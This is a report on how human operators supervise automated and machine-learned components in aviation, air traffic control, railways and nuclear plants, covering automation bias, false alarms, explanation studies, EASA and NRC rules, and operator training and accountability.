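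Taking over from an automated system is also hard. Operators of manually controlled plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time and must act on very little information. Manual skills also fade without use, and operators need them most when something has gone wrong.

Bainbridge's most serious objection is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, then asks a person to confirm that those decisions are right. The operator can judge only whether they look broadly acceptable. A learned component has no complete written specification, so the operator has even less to check against.

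Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a learned controller keeps the water level in a steam generator steady by opening a valve a little further each hour as a leak grows. The level looks normal until the valve is fully open, then drops quickly. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual changes, such as the valve's steady opening, and to fail obviously.

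Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within seconds, as they can in a pressurised water reactor. She argued that engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. That is still a good test of any design that depends on a very fast human response. Thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

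### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) define misuse as relying too much on automation, and disuse as neglecting automation that would help. They define abuse as designers and managers automating a function without considering how it will affect people's performance.

Misuse often begins with complacency, which means checking a system too little because it has worked well so far. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* defines automation bias as the tendency to defer to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available. A pilot makes an error of commission by accepting a recommended diversion to an airport listed as closed in the weather report, and an error of omission by forgetting to configure the aircraft for landing because they believe the system will do it. EASA expects errors of commission to become more likely as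 systems gain authority.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, give examples of both misuse and disuse. After the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the ship drifted off course for 24 hours without the crew intervening, then ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to keep operators from switching the process to manual.

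Calibration is the match between trust and reliability. Lee and See add two qualities. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when the system's capability changes. Specificity is whether the trust attaches to a particular function or situation, or to the system as a whole. Daedalean's runway network, for example, was far less accurate on unfamiliar runways. A pilot who trusted it moderately everywhere might be right on average, but would trust it too little at a familiar airport and too much at a new one.

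Choosing operators who are suspicious of automation would not necessarily help. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) that measured people's complacency about automation with a questionnaire. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the more complacent group detected 53.4% of its failures and the less complacent group 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but present this as an idea for further research.

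A safety case that multiplies the component's error rate by the operator's can underestimate the risk, because an operator who rarely sees an error may check less carefully. Suppose a component gives a wrong answer once in 100 times and the operator catches 90% of the errors, so 1 answer in 1,000 is an uncaught error. The developers then reduce the component's error rate to 1 in 1,000. If the operator still caught 90% of the errors, 1 answer in 10,000 would be an uncaught error. If the share caught falls to 30%, the rate is 7 in 10,000, which is seven times what the safety case assumes and only slightly better than the original 10 in 10,000.

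### Two accidents without machine learning

In the Air France 447 and Boeing 737 MAX accidents, conventional automation, not machine learning, put the crews in a position that a learned component could also create.

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected, as designed. The aircraft was still flyable, but the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings stalled and no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew did not recover from the stall.

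Then the warning made things worse. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the computers treated the sensor data as invalid and silenced the warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

Too much trust in automation only partly explains this accident, though people often cite it as an example. The alert made it clear that the autopilot had failed and the crew had control, but not what was happening to the aircraft. They suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had hardly practised, while working out which instruments to believe. Bainbridge had predicted almost exactly this difficulty.

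The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The original version relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, but assumed in its safety assessment that if MCAS activated wrongly, pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and use an existing procedure to stop it.

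False sensor readings repeatedly activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, while the crews also faced a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had encountered the same fault on the same plane and landed safely after switching off the electric trim that MCAS used. Crews could therefore prevent a crash, but Boeing's analysis had assumed they would do so reliably.

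The Ethiopian Airlines crew also switched off the electric trim. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force on the tail. An off switch is useful only if the operator can still control the system after using it, so designers need to test the recovery as well as the switch.

### An alarm that is usually false

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley. Designers often set the balance between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the fault is.

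Suppose a fault occurs in 1 shift in 1,000, and a detector catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal shifts. Over 100,000 shifts, the detector would on average catch 99 faults, miss 1, and raise 999 false alarms.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No fault | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9%, are real. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* makes the same point about cars. Because collisions are rare, even a sensitive detector with a low false alarm rate may give mostly false warnings.

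An operator who works 200 shifts a year would hear an alarm about twice a year and a real one about once in five years. The chance that the first five alarms are all false is 0.91⁵, or about 62%, so after more than two years most operators would never have heard a real alarm, even though the manufacturer could truthfully call the detector 99% accurate.

Ignoring the alarm would still be a mistake. It raises the probability of a fault from 0.1% to 9%, so a response is worthwhile if missing a fault would do more than about ten times as much harm as responding unnecessarily. The detector's silence deserves much more trust, because only about 1 in 99,000 shifts without an alarm has a fault. An operator with calibrated trust would relax when the detector is quiet and check every alarm while expecting most to be false, which is difficult to keep up for years.

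In laboratory experiments where half or fewer of the alarms were real, most participants who had no information to check whether an alarm was valid left a significant number unanswered. This cry-wolf effect was much weaker when participants had this information, so a display that lets operators check an alarm quickly may help more than a louder alarm.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect…* explains that designers usually make detectors very sensitive because they assume a miss is worse than a false alarm. It cites earlier work showing that a person with a detector may outperform the person alone only when the false alarm rate is fairly low.

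If operators responded to only half of the alarms in the table, they would deal with about 50 of the 100 faults. A less sensitive detector might catch only 80 faults but give a false alarm in just 1 normal shift in 10,000. About 90 alarms would sound in 100,000 shifts, and 80 of them would be real. If operators responded to 95% of these alarms, they would deal with 76 faults, about 26 more than with the more sensitive detector.

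A second detector could also help. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it confirms 98 of the 99 real alarms and only 10 of the 999 false ones, so about 91% of the confirmed alarms are real. A shared cause of error, such as fog, would invalidate this calculation, as with the pair of obstacle detectors discussed earlier.

### Experiments with air traffic controllers

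Many developers hope that explanations will help operators decide when to trust a learned component. The European project MAHALO tested this with working air traffic controllers. Its system suggested how to keep two aircraft from coming too close together.

*Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* reports two simulations, with 20 and 16 controllers. In a preliminary test, the researchers recorded how each controller resolved conflicts and used the data to train personal models. In the main experiment, every controller received some suggestions that imitated their own style, some that followed the group's average, and some from a model that optimised the solution. The display showed a line for the suggested course, a more detailed diagram of the available solutions, or the diagram with a written explanation.

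Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, report that controllers responded more positively when a suggestion was closer to the separation distance they preferred. The amount of explanation had no significant effect on average, but explanation helped controllers compare the suggestion with their own preference, and they responded more positively if the two matched. Advice based on the group's average had no added benefit.

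Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that controllers do not need transparency as long as the system is doing the right thing. This is true but not very useful, because controllers don't know in advance when the system will do the wrong thing. Their results show how controllers responded to advice, not how often controllers caught unsafe advice. A controller who accepts a suggestion because it looks familiar may be showing good judgement or automation bias.

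Personalised advice can also reinforce a controller's mistakes. If a controller tends to overlook a certain kind of conflict, a model trained to imitate that controller may overlook it too. The controller would then take the model's agreement as confirmation, although it adds no independent evidence. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend against systems that only imitate the individual, mainly because they may give suboptimal solutions. The lack of an independent check seems at least as strong a reason.

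Their paper gives no effect sizes, leaving the detailed results to a separate report. The size of the experiment gives some idea of what it could have missed. In a simple comparison where n people each try two displays, the smallest average difference that researchers have an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

d ≈ 2.8/√n

where d is in standard deviations of the individual differences. With 36 people, d is about 0.47, which is a moderate effect. The experiment was more complicated than this, but a small benefit from explanations could easily have gone unnoticed.

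ARTIMATION, another European project, tested three levels of explanation for a conflict-resolution algorithm with 10 experienced controllers and 11 students. By the same formula, a test of this size could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.6 standard deviations, and a comparison between the controllers and the students could reliably detect only much larger ones. The project also tested a tool for predicting delays with nine participants, according to its summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database.

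The MAHALO results give no good evidence that explanations improve decisions, and they don't show a general increase in acceptance. Cocchioni and colleagues warn that more transparency can reduce acceptance by revealing that the system works differently from the controller. Lower acceptance might be good if the system is wrong.

A better experiment would mix known errors into the advice. Suppose explanations raised controllers' acceptance of correct suggestions from 80% to 90%, but also raised their acceptance of wrong ones from 30% to 40%. Controllers would probably report more trust in the system, but they would also accept a third more of its errors. Neither a trust questionnaire nor the overall acceptance rate could reveal the increase in accepted errors.

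The timing of an explanation also matters. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a display that lets controllers replay how an automated agent classified each conflict, which strategy it selected and how the flight plans changed. The developers intend it for validation and for review after training scenarios, and think so much detail would be an unnecessary burden during routine work. This division is sensible because an instructor can spend ten minutes on a decision that a controller has to judge in a few seconds.

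### What EASA asks for

EASA told Asia-Pacific regulators in September 2026 that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests asking applicants whether the human role they expect is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. The role assumed in the 737 MAX assessment would have been hard to justify in answer to that question. The question will matter more for the Level 3 systems in EASA's draft third concept paper, where the human may work remotely or not be present at all.

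EASA's 2024 guidance sets detailed objectives for operational explanations, meaning information on how or why the system produced an output, given to the operator in time to use it. EASA doesn't ask for new kinds of explanation at Level 1A, where existing display design rules apply. From Level 1B up, the applicant has to consider what explanation the user needs for each relevant output.

The explanation should be clear and help the user judge whether the output is appropriate. For a recommended diversion, it might show which weather report the system used and how it weighed fuel against delay. The applicant also has to decide when to present the explanation. If a system is about to lower the landing gear, the crew should know beforehand, because the extra drag changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, an explanation may only be useful afterwards.

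EASA also wants users to be able to ask for more detail, and accepts that a long explanation can take more attention than it is worth. It suggests that users who trust the system may accept less detailed explanations, while those with low trust may want more. This suggestion is risky, because designers who follow it literally will give the most complacent operators the least information. The amount of detail should depend on the task, the time available and how likely the component is to be wrong in the current conditions.

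The most important objective may be that the explanation must be valid. A convincing but false explanation is worse than none, because it gives the operator a reason to accept a wrong answer. EASA suggests ways to meet most of the other objectives, but it states this one in a single sentence and suggests none. An applicant could test validity by changing the factor given in the explanation and checking whether the output changes as expected. If the stated reason for rejecting an airport is crosswind, removing the crosswind should make the airport acceptable, unless there was another reason to reject it.

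EASA expects the system to diagnose a failure and alert the user to what went wrong and how it affects the output. The alert's colours and sounds must fit the rest of the cockpit, where red already has a fixed meaning. The system should also choose a suitable channel, for example by showing a message on the display when the pilot is busy with the radio. These requirements are reasonable for failures that the system can detect, but they do not help when it gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

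The user should also receive timely information when the system is operating in unsafe conditions, and instructions for what to do when a monitor detects low confidence or an input outside the operating domain. For a pilot, "disconnect the guidance and go around" (abandon the landing and climb away) would be more useful than "exercise caution", which doesn't specify an action.

At Level 2A, the user must have an opportunity to double-check or veto the system's decisions. EASA compares this to one pilot confirming another's action before it takes effect. The comparison works only if the user has another source of information, as a second pilot does when reading the instruments independently. A pilot who sees only the system's conclusion and an "accept" button cannot check the decision. EASA also expects users to make more slips as they have to acknowledge and approve more outputs.

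EASA also suggests letting users switch off the learned function, where relevant, so that its errors do not distract them. Designers then have to show that users can manage without it, even after months of relying on it.

European certification specifications already require aircraft makers to design cockpits that help crews avoid errors and manage the ones they make. The EU's regulation on air traffic management has no equivalent requirements for equipment design, although a safety assessment must cover the people affected by a change. EASA therefore refers developers of controllers' tools to existing handbooks. The lack of requirements is surprising because controllers are among the people most likely to use learned components for decisions that affect safety.

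### How much an operator needs to understand

Some researchers and regulators think operators need to understand how a component reaches its answers. Others think operators only need to know its limits and get a reliable alert when it fails.

Bainbridge argues that if operators must monitor a computer's individual decisions, the computer should use methods, criteria and a speed that they can follow, even if this is less efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with a decision can't trace the reasoning back to find the point of disagreement. Applied strictly, this requirement would rule out most neural networks for any task in which an operator has to check each decision.

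In their review, Lee and See distinguish trust based on performance (how well the system works), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. A driver who knows only that a detector has worked for a year may stop using it after one strange failure. But if the driver knows that the detector compares the camera image with a map, and that the map was out of date, they may still trust it elsewhere.

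One argument against requiring operators to understand a system is that people already use other equipment without understanding it. Ford of Collins Aerospace argued that pilots care whether a function works and alerts them when it fails, not whether it contains a neural network. Lee and See note that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. Pilots can trust certified equipment for similar reasons. Cocchioni and colleagues add that, when time is short, controllers generally prefer to accept any workable solution rather than work out how the system found it.

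Checking a computer's output can also take more effort than the computer saves. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer assistance, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. An explanation for every output could have the same effect.

For many functions, known limits and a reliable alert would be enough. If a conventional computer flags any suggested altitude above the aircraft's limit, and the network's other errors only waste fuel, the pilot has no safety reason to know how the network works. For a camera system, it is hard to make the alert reliable. A pilot who relied on alerts from the three monitors in the runway test described earlier would miss more than half of the network's errors.

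A pilot using a neural network to land needs to know in which conditions it tends to fail, and needs something independent to compare its answer with, such as the view through the window or another landing aid. An explanation is useful if it makes that comparison quicker. A pilot can check "Runway 27, 1.2 nautical miles ahead" this way, but not "confidence 94%". Understanding the network's internal workings would not give the pilot what they need. They can't use a list of weights during a landing, and a heat map showing that the network used the runway part of the image does not show that it measured the runway correctly.

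How well operators need to understand the system depends on which failures they have to catch under the safety case. If they only have to catch failures that trigger an alert, the developers have to show that the alert is reliable and that operators respond to it in time. If they also have to catch errors that trigger no alert, the developers have to introduce such errors without warning in a realistic simulator and count how many the operators find.

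## Training operators to supervise learned components

If a safety case relies on operators to catch a component's errors, someone has to teach them how. The US rules for new reactors describe the usual way of building such training. In the online edition of the federal regulations, eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* defines a "systems approach to training" with five elements:

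1. Analyse the job.
2. Derive learning objectives that describe what the person should be able to do afterwards.
3. Design and deliver training that meets those objectives.
4. Check during training that trainees have mastered them.
5. Revise the training according to how trained people perform on the job.

For a train driver who watches the track with help from an obstacle detector, the analysis starts from what the safety case expects of the driver, such as braking for an obstacle that the detector misses. If it shows that the driver has only 0.9 seconds to start braking, as in the earlier example, the designers have to change the system, because training cannot make drivers reliably that fast.

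"Brakes for a visible obstacle without waiting for the detector" is a much better learning objective than "understands the detector", which an examiner can't test. The fifth step is the hardest with a learned component because the railway may never find out that the detector missed something.

### What a learned component adds

The driver still has to learn everything that drivers learned before. The detector adds at least five subjects.

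| Subject | What the driver might learn | How an examiner could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | The detector is not approved for falling snow or low sun ahead | Describe the conditions and ask whether the driver may rely on it |
| Typical errors | It often misses people lying down | Show a scene and ask what the detector will do |
| Confidence display | A high figure can be wrong in an unfamiliar scene | Show a confident wrong answer |
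| Overriding | Brake on sight, whatever the detector shows | Make the detector miss an obstacle without warning |
| Working without it | Drive the route with the detector off | Switch it off for a whole run |

Asking drivers to predict the detector's output is a direct test of calibration, and a better one than asking how much they trust it.

The confidence display is the hardest part to teach. The margins of error from Daedalean's runway network were far too narrow on unfamiliar runways, so they would have misled pilots who had learned to rely on them where those pilots most needed help. In the study *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, information about the automation's confidence did not help people use the automation more accurately. Developers should have to show that the display is accurate before anyone trains operators to use it.

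### Licences and regular checks

Each industry ties an operator's qualification to a particular machine or place.

| Operator | Qualification | What it covers | Regular check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilot, Europe | Licence and type rating | A type of aircraft | Proficiency check every year |
| Air traffic controller, Europe | Licence and unit endorsement | Particular positions at one control centre | Endorsement lasts up to three years |
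| Train driver, EU | Licence and certificate | Named lines and types of train | At least every three years, or after a year away from a route |
| Reactor operator, US | Licence for a plant | That plant's controls and procedures | Requalification cycle of up to two years, with a yearly operating test |

Existing training arrangements are not tied to a version of a trained model, but they could include some of the new material. Train drivers already learn the signals, gradients and speed limits of each route. A railway could add the places where its detector performs badly, such as a cutting where the winter sun shines straight into the camera. Air traffic controllers could learn where a conflict predictor is weak in their own airspace.

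eCFR's *Simulation facilities* covers the plant-referenced simulators that American reactor operators train on, each of which reproduces a specific plant. The operators' tests are based partly on an analysis of their duties and partly on reports of past events, according to CustomsMobile's *Operating tests*. If utilities reported the mistakes of learned components in the same way, examiners could base test questions on them.

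Aviation regulators have not yet set detailed duties for this training. In its 2024 guidance, EASA treats competence as a matter for the organisations that develop or use AI, and lists training among the areas whose rules may have to change. The first rule proposal calls only in general terms for expertise in industry and the authorities. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez expects schools to teach EASA's three levels of AI and suggests starting with a general AI literacy course for staff. Pilots would learn from the levels how authority is divided between human and AI, but not where a particular component goes wrong.

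### What Part 53 changes

Part 53 is a new set of US licensing rules for reactors of any type. The NRC published it on 30 March 2026, effective 29 April, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule*. Developers can still choose the older rules.

Those older rules fix the minimum number of licensed operators on each shift. The NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) traces these minimums to the aftermath of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and notes that they could be too high or too low for a new design. Under Part 53, the applicant proposes its own staffing and justifies it by analysis. The staffing plan must state how many reactors each operator is responsible for. If the applicant intends to control several sites from one room, the plan should cover that too.

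The larger change is for plants that need no human action to stay safe, which the rule calls "self-reliant-mitigation facilities". eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* sets five conditions:

- The plant meets its safety criteria without relying on anyone to act.
- The risk assessment confirms this for the events analysed.
- No function needed for safety depends on a credited human action.
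- Credible human errors cannot disable the safety features, and equipment failures do not create a need for manual operation.
- The plant's layers of protection do not depend on important human actions either.

These plants can use "generally licensed" operators. The NRC approves the plant's training and examination programme instead of licensing each person. The table compares these operators with individually licensed ones, using eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* and *Training, examination, and proficiency program*.

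| | Individually licensed | Generally licensed |
|---|---|---|
| First examination | The NRC approves each examination and reviews the graded papers | The NRC approves the programme and may observe |
| Requalification | Complete examination at least every 24 months | At an interval set in the approved programme |
| After a failed requalification | Off duty until retrained and re-examined | The same |
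| Simulator | Must match the plant closely enough for the training | The same |

The rule does not mention machine learning here, but it defines automation broadly enough to include a learned controller. In a self-reliant plant, an operator supervising such a controller would not be a safety barrier, because the plant has to be safe even if the operator does nothing. This is much better than training operators to act as a safety barrier, a role that people perform badly.

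Operators still have two demanding duties. eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires that they be able to shut the reactor down immediately from where they are. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* requires that one of them approve any emergency action that departs from the plant's licence conditions. An operator would probably face that decision only if the safety analysis had missed something, and would have had little practice, so Bainbridge's irony applies even though the plant was designed to avoid it.

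Part 53 also allows load following, in which a plant changes its output automatically to match demand. According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the older rules do not allow this. A protection system with cautious limits, an automated control system or a licensed operator must be able to reject a dangerous demand immediately. The wording doesn't exclude a learned control system, but a simple protection system would be much easier to justify.

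Very small reactors may need even less from their operators. The NRC's *Proposed Part 57* would let applicants include remote or autonomous operation and adjust staffing and qualifications to match. It was still a proposal in May 2026.

### Practising with automation that fails

Warning people that automation can fail is much less effective than letting them see it fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested 23 engineering students on a simulated spacecraft life-support system (*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, 2008). An automated aid raised alarms and diagnosed faults. All the students were told that the aid might fail, but only half saw it fail in training, when it missed two out of ten faults.

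In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the participants who had only been warned, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18.2% of those who had practised with misses. When the aid later missed another fault, 22.2% of the warned group and 18.2% of the practised group overlooked it. The warned group had learned almost as much from one real failure as the other group had from training, but on a railway that first failure could cause an accident.

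The benefit did not extend to a different failure. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of participants followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the readings that proved it wrong. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe a similar effect as "looking-but-not-seeing". Training therefore needs to have people say what a reading means, as well as open the right display.

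An earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues found the reverse. Participants who had practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not monitor the system more closely when there was no alarm. A course should therefore include each type of failure the operator has to catch.

These experiments used small groups of students. A review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, even among experts. The students' results are compatible with that conclusion, because practice reduced one kind of error without eliminating it. The review's conclusion is a strong reason not to assume in a safety case that a trained operator will catch nearly everything.

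Instructors often simulate failures by switching a system off, which is easier for operators to handle than a system that gives wrong answers. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, an aid that gave a wrong answer reduced the accuracy of people's diagnoses much more than one that became unavailable. Manzey and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder, in which pilots given wrong advice about ice on the aircraft did worse than with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice.

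### Recent trials with AI advice

Newer trials mostly involve doctors, who do a different task from pilots but also have to judge confident answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course and could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. The researchers put serious errors into some of the advice given to half of the doctors.

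The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the doctors' average diagnostic accuracy was 73.3% with the flawed advice and 84.9% with error-free advice. The flawed advice contained errors in only three of the six cases, so if accuracy was the same on the other three, it fell by about 23 percentage points on the cases with errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the 20 hours of general training helped, but it does show that doctors who had the training were still much less accurate when the advice was wrong.

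Experience also helps people catch wrong suggestions, but it doesn't protect them enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, compared with 79.7% and 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists.

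*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that ordinary use may teach so little because it lacks feedback. Participants answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an AI assistant and could then change their answers. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the right assistant 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time, a difference the researchers do not treat as meaningful.

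Operators often work without such feedback. A controller who accepts a suggested course change sees that the aircraft stayed apart, but not whether a better solution existed. Airlines, railways and control centres could use recordings from in-service monitoring to show operators a regular sample of correct and incorrect outputs. This would probably improve calibration more than further lectures on automation bias, though nobody has yet tested it on operators of learned components in these industries. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of human decisions made with AI, found only mixed results from attempts to improve reliance.

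### Keeping manual skills

Operators also need to be able to work without the component, and some skills fade faster than others. In a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are usually automated, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument.

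A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues suggests that learned components can have a similar effect. It covered 19 experienced doctors in Poland who began using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. They found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they examined without it afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so differences between the patients or heavier workloads could explain some of the fall.

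Operators can also come to rely more on automation as their skills fade. The research reviewed in *Understanding Is Key* suggests that operators tend to take manual control when they are more confident in themselves than in the automation. If drivers rarely practise without the detector, they may lose both the skill and the confidence to overrule it. Regular runs with the detector off would maintain both, but the railway would have to lower the speed where necessary.

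### A sample simulator session

This session is for a light-aircraft pilot who uses a camera-based landing aid like Daedalean's. The pilot flies 12 short approaches in about an hour. The aid works correctly on seven and fails or is unsuitable on five. The order changes from pilot to pilot. The aid's limits are illustrative and do not come from a regulator.

| Approaches | What the instructor sets up | Correct response | Limit |
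|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | The aid works correctly | Use it and land | At most one needless go-around |
| 1 | Guidance stops with an alert | Go around | Climbing within 5 seconds |
| 1 | The aid confidently follows the parallel runway | Notice that it is not the assigned runway and go around | By 500 feet |
| 1 | The database gives the runway width as 45 metres, but it is 30 | Compare the aid's height with the altimeter and go around | By 200 feet |
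| 1 | Guidance drifts towards the runway edge, with a narrow margin of error displayed | Compare it with the view and go around | By 200 feet |
| 1 | The light is below the aid's approved minimum, but guidance still appears | Leave it off and land by hand | Never uses it |

The wrong runway width makes the aid overestimate distance and height by half. At 300 feet it shows 450 feet, so an aircraft that relied on it would level off too late before touchdown. The approaches without failures test for disuse, since a pilot could otherwise pass by rejecting the aid every time.

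The pilot must stay within every limit to pass. Three of the failures give no alert. A pilot who usually catches half of such failures would still catch all three in one session out of eight (0.5³), while a pilot who usually catches 95% would miss at least one in about one session out of seven. The session can therefore identify some pilots who need more practice, but it measures individual ability only roughly.

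Developers can learn more by pooling results across pilots. To show with 95% confidence that pilots catch a particular silent error at least 90% of the time, they need 29 pilots who all catch it, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.05. Each pilot should meet the error as the first failure of the session, because people become more alert after a failure. Even then, the result will overstate how often pilots would catch the error in flight, because they expect trouble in a simulator. Hiding one failure in a session about something else would give a more realistic figure.

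Afterwards, the instructor replays every approach with the aircraft's true position next to the aid's estimate, so pilots learn when they were right to trust the aid as well as when they were wrong.

### Where training reaches its limits

Instructors can teach operators that a network does badly on unfamiliar runways, but not a pattern of errors that nobody has found. Some errors may have no pattern that a person could recognise. Practice with known failures may not prepare operators for these errors, since Bahner and colleagues found that practice with one failure did not help with another.

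The best available approach is to teach operators a habit that works whatever caused the error. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical paper, recommends that doctors make their own assessment before they see the AI's, and that they practise on cases where the AI's advice is deliberately wrong. A pilot could likewise judge whether the aircraft is too high or too low before looking at the guidance. This takes time, and it doesn't work if the pilot can't see the runway either.

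Updates can also make an operator's knowledge of a model misleading, since a new version might be better in fog and worse at dusk. If a developer releases a retrained model every three months, a reactor operator who takes a complete examination every 24 months could work with eight versions between examinations. Each update that changes the pattern of errors should come with a short briefing and, where operators have to catch those errors, a new simulator exercise. The simulator must also run the new version. This is difficult for camera systems, because a network may make different mistakes on computer-generated pictures than on real ones.

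Training also can't prevent several vehicles from needing a remote supervisor's help at once. If one person supervises ten trains, and each needs help for three minutes every two hours, then when one train needs help, the chance that at least one of the other nine already does is 1 − 0.975⁹, or about 20%. If fog stops all ten at once, the last waits 27 minutes before the supervisor starts on it. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that complacency appears when several tasks compete for attention, as they do in this job. The number of vehicles per supervisor should therefore be based on tests of the worst shared failure rather than on the average workload.

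### Who is accountable for following wrong advice

Legal responsibility depends on the country and the type of claim. American rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans should keep ultimate responsibility, but also that they must be the only decision-makers and that systems nobody can understand are unsuitable. Pilots can reasonably accept responsibility on those terms. It would be unfair to hold them responsible for a decision they had neither the time nor the information to check.

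The operator should be responsible for using the component within its limits and following the training. The operating organisation should be responsible for the training, the workload and the procedures, and the developer for the component's behaviour and the safety case's assumptions about people. These responsibilities can overlap. An EU directive due to cover products sold after 9 December 2026 makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof of negligence, even if someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. Nuclear accidents have separate liability rules.

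European aviation law also includes the principle of just culture, under which organisations should not punish staff for actions that fit their experience and training, but need not tolerate gross negligence or deliberate violations. A useful test is whether other people with the same training would have done the same. If three-quarters of them follow the same wrong diagnosis in a simulator, as in Bahner and colleagues' experiment, punishing an operator who did so in service would not make the plant safer. A pilot who knowingly ignored clear instructions not to use a landing aid in the dark would have a much weaker defence.

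Training records can help to settle whether an operator should have been expected to catch a failure in a learned component. Part 53 requires nuclear plants to keep operators' examination answers and details of any extra training, so an investigator could check whether the operator had ever practised responding to the failure that occurred. If the records show only a general course on AI, the company had no good reason to expect the operator to catch the failure.
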